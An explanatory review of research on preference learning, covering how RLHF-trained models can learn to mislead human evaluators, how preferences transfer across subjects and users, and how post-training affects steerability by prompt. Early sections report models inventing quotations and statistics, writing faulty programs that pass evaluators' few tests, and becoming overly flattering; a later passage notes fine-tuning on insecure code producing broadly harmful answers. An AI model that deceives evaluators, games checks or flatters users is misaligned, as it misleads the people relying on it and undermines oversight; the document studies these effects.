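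In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this gap with human evaluators. Their models either answered questions about long stories and argued for each answer, or wrote computer programs. For the story questions, they trained one reward model on judgements from that task and another on general Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, much like those evaluators tend to write.

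Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, with the story available, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators approved more of their answers. The study measured how convincing wrong answers were using cases that the models got wrong both before and after training.

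| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, evaluators also gave wrong answers the highest confidence rating more often. The trained model invented quotations and statistics that sounded more plausible than those the original model invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy rose and its wrong answers misled people far less.

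Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They found that the training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not received the stories at all. The language model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, but it was still rewarded for arguing persuasively.

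Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model that could read the full stories and reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but again cut its stories short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original result.

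They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either. The human data still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but not how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

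Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond that experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

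### Approval now and on reflection

Wen and colleagues distinguish three standards that developers often treat as one: the reward model's score, the verdict of a person with a few minutes, and the verdict of careful experts with unlimited time, which might be different. A model can match the quick verdict on held-out cases and still fail to match the careful one. Any claim that a model matches human preferences therefore depends on how much the judges knew and how long they had.

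*RLHS* (2025) aimed to train on more considered judgements by having simulated raters score advice only after learning what had happened to the person who followed it. Ordinary RLHF produced higher satisfaction at the time of the conversation, but training on these delayed ratings produced higher satisfaction afterwards and better outcomes. Language models supplied the feedback for training, so the result depends on how well they imitate people judging advice in hindsight.

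Some recorded choices may not express a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when a researcher asks for one. In two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that inconsistent answers can change what a model learns, but it does not show that the remaining verdicts are better. Removing raters also changes whose opinions count, and some people may be inconsistent because they find the question hard.

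Style still matters. LMSYS answers the complaint about formatting by saying that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". The user who wants an answer about bread in everyday words has a preference about style, and a model that learns to use such words has learned that preference.

Preference votes are hard to interpret when people treat style as a sign of something else. One reader may prefer a numbered list because it is easy to scan, and would still want it after checking the facts. Another may take the list as a sign of careful research and reject it on finding that half the items are wrong. Both vote for the list at first. A researcher could tell them apart by showing both readers the errors and asking again, but ordinary preference datasets contain only the first vote.

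## Transfer to new tasks and subjects

A model that has learned to predict people's preferences for one kind of text may not predict them well for another. Researchers test this by training the model on human judgements about a source subject and then evaluating it on a target subject for which it had no such training data.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons, and used PPO to fine-tune a language model against it. In 61 per cent of cases, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries of an SFT model ten times larger in 43 per cent of cases.

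The researchers then gave their models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labellers rated the RLHF summaries well above those of SFT models trained on the same Reddit posts. The largest RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. The reward model also transferred, agreeing with labellers on 66.5 per cent of news comparisons, about as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9 per cent).

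The news test was lenient, however. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's own summary, so a model trained to imitate those summaries was a weak baseline. Stiennon and colleagues also spent thousands of hours of labelling on comparisons and did not have the resources to put equal effort into written demonstrations, so RLHF benefited from more human data than SFT.

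*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with LLaMA 7B and added a second task, following instructions. Its new prompts included requests with several steps, each building on the last. GPT-4 judged the answers. RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and new prompts, and its advantage tended to grow as the new prompts became less like the training data. The result was less clear-cut for how far each model's score fell from familiar to new prompts.

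RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that the RLHF models' answers to the same prompt were much more alike than the SFT models'. On some measures, the RLHF models' answers to different prompts were also more alike.

### The generalisation gap

Karouzos and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, with SFT and five kinds of preference optimisation: DPO, KTO, ORPO, and RLHF with either PPO or GRPO. In January 2026 they published results for two shifts, from Reddit summaries to news summaries and from an engineering forum to a cooking forum. A revised version added a third, from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

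For summaries and forum questions, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with one written by a person. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two win rates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{win rate}_{\text{source}} - \text{win rate}_{\text{target}}$$

A model that wins 60 per cent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40 per cent on news has a gap of 20 points. A negative gap means the model did better on the subject it was not trained on.

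The gap in win rates between Reddit and news is easy to misread, because the human answers differ between the two subjects and may be harder to beat in one of them. Before any fine-tuning, Llama won 45 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 16 per cent on news. The gap can also be small because the model learned nothing. After SFT and then DPO on Reddit data, Olmo won 41 per cent on Reddit and 42 per cent on news, about the same as before fine-tuning.

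### From Reddit to the news

These are Llama's win rates in the summarisation test. In the first three columns of figures, all the training data came from Reddit. In the fourth, the researchers mixed news summaries into the SFT stage. In the last, they used pseudo-labels, training examples made by another model.

| Method | Reddit score, Reddit data only | News score, Reddit data only | Gap | News score, news mixed into SFT | News score, pseudo-labels |
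|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 60.7% | 80.2% |

DPO and GRPO scored almost the same on news, and both did far better than SFT on the same posts. DPO's gap between Reddit and news scores is about ten times GRPO's because DPO did so much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues cite this gap and conclude that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO, are brittle, but a developer who cares only about news would have little reason to choose between the two.

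PPO's negative gap does not indicate unusually good transfer either, because its Reddit score fell to 44.3 per cent, from 59.6 per cent for the SFT model it started from. The researchers attribute the drop partly to PPO's instability, which made the model forget some of what it had learned.

Data from the target subject helped most where transfer had been poor. Mixing news summaries into SFT raised Llama's news score by 21 points, to about the level that DPO, PPO and GRPO reached without any news data. Adding news summaries to PPO training made no real difference. The choice of method therefore mattered a good deal when the training data came only from Reddit, and less when it included some news.

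The order of training also mattered. SFT on news and then on Reddit gave a news score of 56.4 per cent, but the reverse order gave only 35.2 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that late training on news made the model lose skills it had gained from Reddit. That can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on news alone reached 54.9 per cent.

### What pseudo-labels teach

Karouzos and colleagues made pseudo-labels by having a larger post-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, summarise the news articles. They marked each of its summaries as preferred and the original human summary as rejected, without having a person compare the two. SFT used only the larger model's summaries, while DPO and the other preference methods used the pairs.

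With this data, SFT alone reached 83.4 per cent on news, the highest score of any method. A tenth of the pseudo-labels worked just as well. When the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, SFT on those summaries raised the news score only from 36.1 to 44.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from having examples about news rather than from the larger model's skill.

The choice of GPT-5-nano as judge may explain more of the results. In a check of 200 pairs from the news and cooking data, GPT-5-nano, which also scored the finished models, preferred the larger model's text to the human text at least 96 per cent of the time. A model that learned to write like the larger one would therefore score well whether or not human readers shared that preference. The researchers compared the judge with people only on forum answers, where individual annotators agreed with it in 62 to 80 per cent of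 the cases in which they had a preference, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Pseudo-labels also made the summaries much more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article. This measure fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data to 0.07 after SFT on pseudo-labels. PPO and GRPO kept more variety with pseudo-labels, at 0.22 and 0.25, but with Reddit data alone, PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than DPO's.

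Low variety need not matter to someone who wants one reliable summary. A more telling problem is that the models trained on pseudo-labels copied a habit from their larger teacher model that news summaries don't normally have. Their summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to say what "the author" argues or describes. This frame appeared in about 10 per cent of their summaries and 10.5 per cent of the larger model's own, but in only about 0.2 per cent of human ones. The judge's scores did not reflect this mimicry.

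### From engineering to cooking

Gaps were small for forum questions, mostly within eight points in either direction. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that people like clear and direct answers on any subject, while news summaries have their own conventions.

Fine-tuning Llama on engineering answers improved its engineering answers but left its cooking answers about the same. Before fine-tuning, Llama won 54.6 per cent of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.4 per cent on cooking questions. After SFT on engineering answers, it won 60.7 and 60.1 per cent. Adding DPO gave 60.7 and 61.5 per cent. The final scores are close because the engineering score rose to near the cooking score, and hardly any of the improvement transferred to cooking.

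The same SFT raised Olmo's cooking score by seven points and its engineering score by less than one. Because the two models responded so differently, they are weak evidence for any rule about how helpfulness transfers.

The model trained only on engineering data also answered cooking questions in an engineering style. When one user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, its answer was that they stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that could smoke or catch fire. The answer from a version also trained on cooking answers during SFT covered stock and gravy. The judge tended to accept both styles as helpful.

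Karouzos and colleagues therefore tried a second judge prompt, with instructions to look for a professional cook's manner and mark down engineering jargon. The DPO model trained on engineering data fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent, while the one trained on pseudo-labels rose from 75.5 to 79.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that the first prompt had failed to detect a mismatch in style.

But a model fine-tuned on real answers from the cooking forum lost 3.5 points under the new prompt, slightly more than the 3.0 lost by the SFT model trained on engineering. Engineering habits can't explain the cooking model's loss, but the new prompt may have favoured a more polished style than real forum users write in. The researchers also chose the rule against jargon themselves, and some cooks may enjoy a technical explanation of where the fat goes.

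### From cybercrime to violence

In the safety test, an automated moderation system scored the models' replies to harmful requests. Both base models scored below 50 per cent. After SFT on the cybercrime data, scores on requests about violence were still 39 to 42 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusing to help with cybercrime doesn't transfer to violence.

Other results in the same test suggest that some models had barely learned to refuse. With a reward model trained on the cybercrime data, GRPO reached only 43.9 per cent on cybercrime and 39.5 per cent on violence. When training did work, it also improved results on violence. KTO, applied directly to the base version of Olmo, raised the cybercrime score from 35.9 to 74.5 per cent and the violence score from 48.2 to 76.5 per cent.

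Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. After training on pseudo-labels that covered only violence and physical harm, Llama scored over 99 per cent on cybercrime with every training method except PPO. However, Olmo's score on violence fell from 95.6 per cent after SFT on pseudo-labels to 63.1 per cent after further training with DPO on the same data.

A model that declined every request would presumably also score close to 100 per cent. To find out whether a model has learned which requests are harmful, a researcher would also have to ask it harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill weeds.

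### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) popularized a simple explanation of such differences. The study tested models on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. Models trained by SFT kept following the rules from their training after the rules had changed. Models trained by reinforcement learning adapted better to new rules and to scenes that looked different.

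Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about preferences. First, the reward depended on whether the model reached the right outcome, which is a matter of fact, not taste. Second, the reinforcement learning started from a model that had already been through SFT. Without SFT, the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to achieve its gains, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

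*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better but looks for the reason in the data. It proposes filtering the examples used for SFT. It also cites earlier work in which small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning. If better examples can remove the difference, memorising is not inherent to SFT.

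The summarisation results partly support the slogan. Trained only on Reddit data, Llama scored 36 per cent on news after SFT and 59 to 60 per cent after reinforcement learning. But DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning, reached 58 per cent. DPO, PPO and GRPO all use information about worse answers, which SFT lacks. With Olmo, ORPO gave the best news score from Reddit data, at 54 per cent, compared with 43 for GRPO and 42 for PPO.

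Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might still have an advantage because PPO and GRPO train on newly generated answers, while DPO trains on fixed pairs. DPO therefore keeps reinforcing whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including incidental features of the source subject. This seems plausible, but the reward model that scores the new answers was trained on the same source comparisons and may have picked up the same incidental features.

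SFT can also generalise without reinforcement learning, as it did to follow-up questions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Whether it generalises seems to depend heavily on how varied its examples are and how similar they are to the new task.

### Transfer nobody intended

Fine-tuning can also change answers on subjects the developer never meant to affect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), the training data consisted of one question, "What's your favorite sports team?", with a different team as the answer each time. One version of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct was trained on 98 answers naming teams from coastal American states, and another on 99 answers naming teams from the South.

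Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. To test this, he asked each version and the original model nine questions he had registered in advance, on subjects such as abortion, gun rights, immigration and the two main parties. The models answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, and he compared the probabilities they gave to their five most likely answers.

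Both fine-tuned versions moved away from the original model, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side, so the expected split didn't appear. Both versions' answers supported gun rights more strongly than the original's did, and also supported abortion. On support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, the original gave a rating of 5, while the fine-tuned versions often gave 0. On gay marriage, the original gave 9 almost every time, but the fine-tuned versions occasionally gave 1.

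Comparing the two versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original. They differed only in which teams they had been trained to favour, so any effect of regional associations should have made them change in different ways. A change they share must have come from something common to both sets of data. Terry suggests that both had learned to give opinions at all, since the original normally responds that it has none.

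He also suggests that the training may have damaged the models. When he asked them to explain some of their more extreme ratings, they sometimes produced a justification, sometimes a correction to a different number, and sometimes nonsense. One explanation of a rating on abortion read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A damaged model might spread its ratings over more digits without acquiring any new political view.

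A third version, fine-tuned on favourite fruits or colours, would have helped to separate these explanations. If it had shifted in the same way, sports would not have been the cause. The experiment also used only one starting model, one training run for each set of teams and one wording for each question. It is good evidence that fine-tuning on a hundred short answers can change replies on unrelated subjects, but it reveals little about how preferences for teams connect to politics.

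In other cases the pattern is clearer, and the models seem to have inferred what sort of person would give the answers in the training data, then answered other questions as that person might. Terry cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers on many other subjects, and models trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds behaved more generally as if they lived in the nineteenth century. *Selective Generalization*, a post on an online forum, reports that fine-tuning a model on seemingly harmless but risky economic choices also made it prefer media that promote conspiracy theories.

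### Broad transfer and correct transfer

A preference learned on one subject can carry over to another where it is wrong. Suppose a model gives long answers to 100 questions about contract law, and people would prefer short answers to 40 of them. After fine-tuning on brief answers about everyday science, one version of the model shortens 90 of the legal answers, including all 40, while another version shortens only those 40.

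The training had a broader effect on the first version, but people would like the second much better. Compared with the original model, the first version improves 40 answers, makes 50 worse and leaves 10 unchanged, for a win rate of 45 per cent if identical answers count as half a win. The second improves 40 and leaves 60 unchanged, for a win rate of 70 per cent. A researcher who measured only how much shorter the legal answers had become would wrongly choose the first version.

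Developers need human judgements about law to find out which answers people want shortened, but they often hope to avoid collecting them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury propose training a reward model on preferences from an easier subject while also training it to represent that subject and the harder one in similar ways. They assume that preferences contain concepts that don't depend on the subject. That is reasonable for a preference such as "answer the question that was asked". But a preference for everyday words may need an exception for law, and a reward model that represents science and law alike could lose the information it needs to make that exception.

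Success on the original subject does not show that a reward model has learned a general concept. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. The strong models could do well on new examples from the same dataset and still fail on other preference datasets, apparently because fine-tuning had shifted them towards features specific to the training dataset. Models that predict purchases may fail in the same way when a shop adds a new product category, because a buyer who always picks the cheapest batteries may not want the cheapest car seat.

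## How fine-tuning affects later steering by prompt

Most people who give examples in a prompt use a post-trained model, which fine-tuning has already moved toward the preferences of an average rater. A user with average tastes may therefore need no examples, while a user with unusual tastes needs examples to overcome what the model learned in fine-tuning. How well the examples do this depends on the model's steerability, its ability to adopt a preference or viewpoint given in the prompt, including one it doesn't favour by default.

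Bayes' rule suggests two ways in which fine-tuning could make a model harder to steer by prompt. First, fine-tuning could strengthen the model's initial assumption about what a new user prefers. With a weak KL penalty, fine-tuning on a 60 per cent preference for short answers can leave a model giving them at odds of about 58 to 1. If the model starts with the same odds that a new user wants short answers, and each example of the user choosing a longer answer divides those odds by nine, two examples are enough to make a preference for long answers more probable. Second, fine-tuning might weaken the model's response to each example. If each one divided the odds by only 1.5, it would take about ten to reach even odds.

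### Eliciting an ability and overriding a default

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) separates two uses of examples in a prompt. Some examples only elicit an ability the model already has, as in the familiar classification tasks where Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm. Others contain information the model can't already have, such as how one person writes emails or answered earlier survey questions, and the model has to adjust its default behaviour to fit them.

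To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks consist of one person's survey answers, ratings or preferences between chatbot replies. Others consist of poems in a given form or random draws from a distribution. The model reads a description of the task and some examples, then predicts the next output. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt layouts with the post-trained versions and kept the best result.

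| Test | Comparisons | Worse after post-training | No significant difference | Better after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on Spectrum Suite's free-text tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on ability benchmarks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts for both accuracy tests add up to one less than the stated total. Two of the seven gains on Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot answers an individual would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On the ability benchmarks, the post-trained models used examples at least as well as the base models, so they hadn't lost the general ability to learn from a prompt.

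Post-training can damage a model's probabilities much more than its accuracy. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent after post-training, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Those losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 22 per cent before post-training and less than 2 per cent after it. The post-trained model was far too confident when it picked the wrong answer.

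Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create defaults too strong for examples to override, or may train models too much on tasks with a single right answer. They didn't test either explanation.

Other comparisons have mixed results. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how often models go along with a belief in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Most base models did so at least as often as their post-trained versions, but post-trained Qwen3 8B did so 18 per cent more often than its base version. A lower rate isn't always worse, since users often want a model to resist a false claim. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made Llama more likely to put a person's preference above a cultural norm, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norm. The effect of post-training therefore probably depends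 on what the training data rewarded.

### Training a model to use examples

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT that gives a base model practice in adapting to examples. Each training sequence is built from one source, such as a single person's survey answers, in four steps:

- Write a short description of the task, and leave it out of about a fifth of the sequences.
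- Add many inputs and outputs from that source in random order, such as survey questions and the person's answers.
- Have the model predict each output from everything before it.
- Count only the output tokens in the loss, so that the model doesn't learn to write the descriptions or questions.

With a description *z*, inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the loss for one sequence is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi\big(y_j \mid z,\; x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, y_{j-1},\; x_j\big)$$

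The model has only the description and the question when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can lower the loss by inferring what the person is like from the earlier ones. Ordinary SFT on single requests doesn't train this skill. When there is no description, the first output doesn't count towards the loss, because the model would have nothing to base a prediction on.

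The researchers trained each base model with one pass through the data, then tested it on tasks from data sources kept out of training. In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, the trained model's loss was lower than the base model's in 14 and equal in one. Its accuracy was about the same in ten, higher in three and lower in two. So the method mostly kept the base model's steerability and improved its probabilities, but rarely made it better at picking the right answer.

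Spectrum Tuning also made the models easier to use without examples. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, the tuned Gemma produced about 40 different valid answers in 100 attempts when given only a description of the task, compared with five or six for the ordinary post-trained version. The tuned models' probabilities were closer to real distributions, mostly of people's answers, than the base model's in ten of 21 cases, about as close in ten and less close in one.

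Ordinary post-training seems to hide steerability more than it destroys it. If multiple-choice loss is scaled to 1.00 for standard Spectrum Tuning, which starts from base models, the ordinary post-trained models averaged 2.62. Applying Spectrum Tuning to those post-trained models reduced the loss to 1.08.

However, the resulting models generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on standard ability tests, and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". They are better suited to predicting what people will say than to serving as assistants.

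### Training toward one side of a disagreement

Finished models differ from their base versions in many ways, so comparing them can't show which part of post-training reduced steerability. Dierking and colleagues controlled the training themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite sides of one of six cultural values. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

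For each value, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, making twelve copies per model. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest. They then measured three things on the held-out questions:

- The default is the action the model chooses when the prompt mentions no viewpoint.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to take either side. It must succeed with both, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero.
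- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can tell which action matches a description of each side.

These are the averages for Llama 3.1 after SFT, and after the further training on recognition described below:

| Held-out multiple-choice questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
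| Both sides followed when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training had almost the same effect on questions about work and family as on new questions about the subjects used in training. The models had learned to favour one side of a value, not just particular answers about travel or education. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

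A stronger KL penalty preserved steerability better than it preserved the model's default behaviour. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the model came to favour the trained side by default at every setting. But steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent with a KL penalty weight of 2 and fell below 25 per cent with a weight of 0.05. A model can therefore favour one side by default and still give the other view on request.

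Some disagreement in the training labels made little difference. In RLHF with Llama, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. With the weakest KL penalty, the model still chose the majority side by default on 93 per cent of held-out questions, compared with 92 per cent when all the labels agreed. That fell to 70 per cent when they reversed 45 per cent of the answers.

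The near-zero steerability score applies only to multiple choice, the format used in training. Dierking and colleagues also had the models answer in their own words, and a language model rated how well each answer supported the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When Llama was told to argue against the side used in its training, its average rating was 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. The trained model therefore supported the opposing side less strongly, but it usually still supported it when asked.

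### Can't or won't

Dierking and colleagues distinguish "can't" failures, where the model can't identify the answer an instruction calls for, from "won't" failures, where it can identify that answer but still gives the one it favours. "Can't" failures were much more common, since the model had also failed the recognition test on most questions where steering failed.

One experiment tested whether restoring recognition would restore steerability by training the one-sided Llama models to identify which action matched a stated principle. This training covered both sides but never told the models to adopt either. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90 per cent.

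The default mostly persisted, with two exceptions. The copy trained to favour short-term over long-term benefits chose the short-term side on only 35 per cent of questions, and the copy trained to favour competition and success chose that side on 74 per cent. Some copies also became worse at writing, and one gave usable free-form answers only 21 per cent of the time.

Dierking and colleagues do not conclude that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training the model on one may have directly taught it to respond to the other.

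The paper's figures also suggest that recognition and steerability are only loosely linked. Before any training, Llama followed both sides on 88 per cent of questions but recognised both on only 76 per cent, so it must have followed both on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test. In a smaller experiment, the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans in Pew Research Center surveys. One-sided training lowered steerability on political questions from 46 to 31 per cent, while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition training then raised both to about 65 per cent.

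A developer can use the remedy without knowing why it works. Like Spectrum Tuning applied to post-trained models, it can restore much of a model's steerability without starting again from the base version.

### Setting the default

Restoring steerability helps only users who say what they want. Everyone else gets the default, which Dierking and colleagues try to control with stance-distribution matching, the practical version of their target mix of perspectives. One language model picks out the training prompts on which a value matters, and another rates each answer's position *s* on a seven-point scale. The answer then earns a bonus proportional to

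$$\log \frac{\text{target}(s)}{\text{current}(s)}$$

where "current" is the share of recent answers at that position. If the target is 25 per cent and only 10 per cent of recent answers took the position, the bonus is positive, at about 0.9. If 50 per cent did, it is negative, at about −0.7.

In one of two test runs, an ordinary reward pushed the model toward competition and success, raising its default on that value from 43 to 97 per cent. In the same run, its answers about hierarchy moved closer to their target mix, with the KL divergence falling from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence on a different value fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

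The method pools answers across questions, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Everyone who asked a given question would then get the same view. Dierking and colleagues also left open whether a model stays steerable after this training.

A prompt can't easily produce such a mixture. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 separate requests, and switched to B when they swapped the percentages.

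Adding examples barely reduced the gap between the requested and actual shares, which averaged 52 percentage points over five such tasks with a plain request and 50 with examples. This gap is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. When the model could state the percentages in a single reply, the gap was 3 points.

Jang and colleagues also tracked the gap in OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage of its training. The gap grew from 24 points for the base model to 32 after SFT, 41 after DPO and 44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A user who wants one kind of answer may never notice this problem, but it matters to a researcher who runs a model many times to imitate a population.

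### Tests on frontier models

The evidence that fine-tuning reduces steerability comes mostly from small open models and deliberately one-sided training. Commercial developers train on many values and tasks at once, often including instructions to take on a role. They also rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can test how well the finished models follow a prompt but can't measure what post-training changed.

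Recent models follow simple requests well. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) had models argue as people with opposing interests, such as a security official and a civil-rights activist. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro shifted in the expected direction on all ten values tested. When told to favour a particular value, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max made it their top priority in all 20 cases, even for values such as power and hedonism that they had ranked low.

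Requests for a precise trade-off are harder. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave models medical cases and told them how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is *c* times as bad, a model should recommend emergency care whenever

$$P(\text{emergency}) > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 9 per cent for *c* = 10 and 91 per cent for *c* = 0.1. The researchers asked each model separately for its probabilities and its recommendations, and worked out which value of *c* its decisions implied.

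GPT-5.4 followed the stated priorities closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to them without reasoning, but followed them much better when they reasoned first. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Reluctance to neglect patients can't fully explain this, because the model also fell short when told to be extremely cautious.

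Some defaults are harder to change than others. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2025, and found that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted strongly in both directions. The least steerable models stayed close to their defaults on values such as benevolence, even when strongly prompted against them. A developer may well want this resistance, but it is harder to see why one would want GPT-5-mini's failure in *Geometry of Values* (2026). The model chose honesty over justice 64.5 per cent of the time without instructions and 61.8 per cent of the time when told to put honesty first. It could mostly reverse its other priorities on request, though less well in Hindi.

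These tests used instructions, but Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) also tried few-shot prompts in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups to save from death. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, and others included three examples in which the smaller group was saved. Across all kinds of cue, choices shifted by 15 percentage points on average.

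About 18 per cent of the significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the cue, and 75 per cent did for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Few-shot examples were among the cues least likely to backfire. When the models reasoned before answering, the effect of few-shot examples grew sharply, while the effect of a user's stated preference shrank. However, the users had only mentioned a preference and had not told the model to follow it.

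## Transfer to people who gave no training data

Most people who use an assistant supplied none of its training data, so its answers reflect the judgements of a much smaller group. A developer can train one model for everyone and hope that other people share those judgements. A more ambitious option is to train a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices or a written description.

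### One model for everyone

In OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, labellers who had produced no training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices also predicted other labellers' choices well. OpenAI took this as a sign that its models had not simply overfitted to the people who trained them, but said more study was needed of broader groups of users and of requests on which people disagree.

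The caution was justified because the new labellers came from the same two firms as the old ones. The results would have been the same even if the wider public had disagreed with all the labellers.

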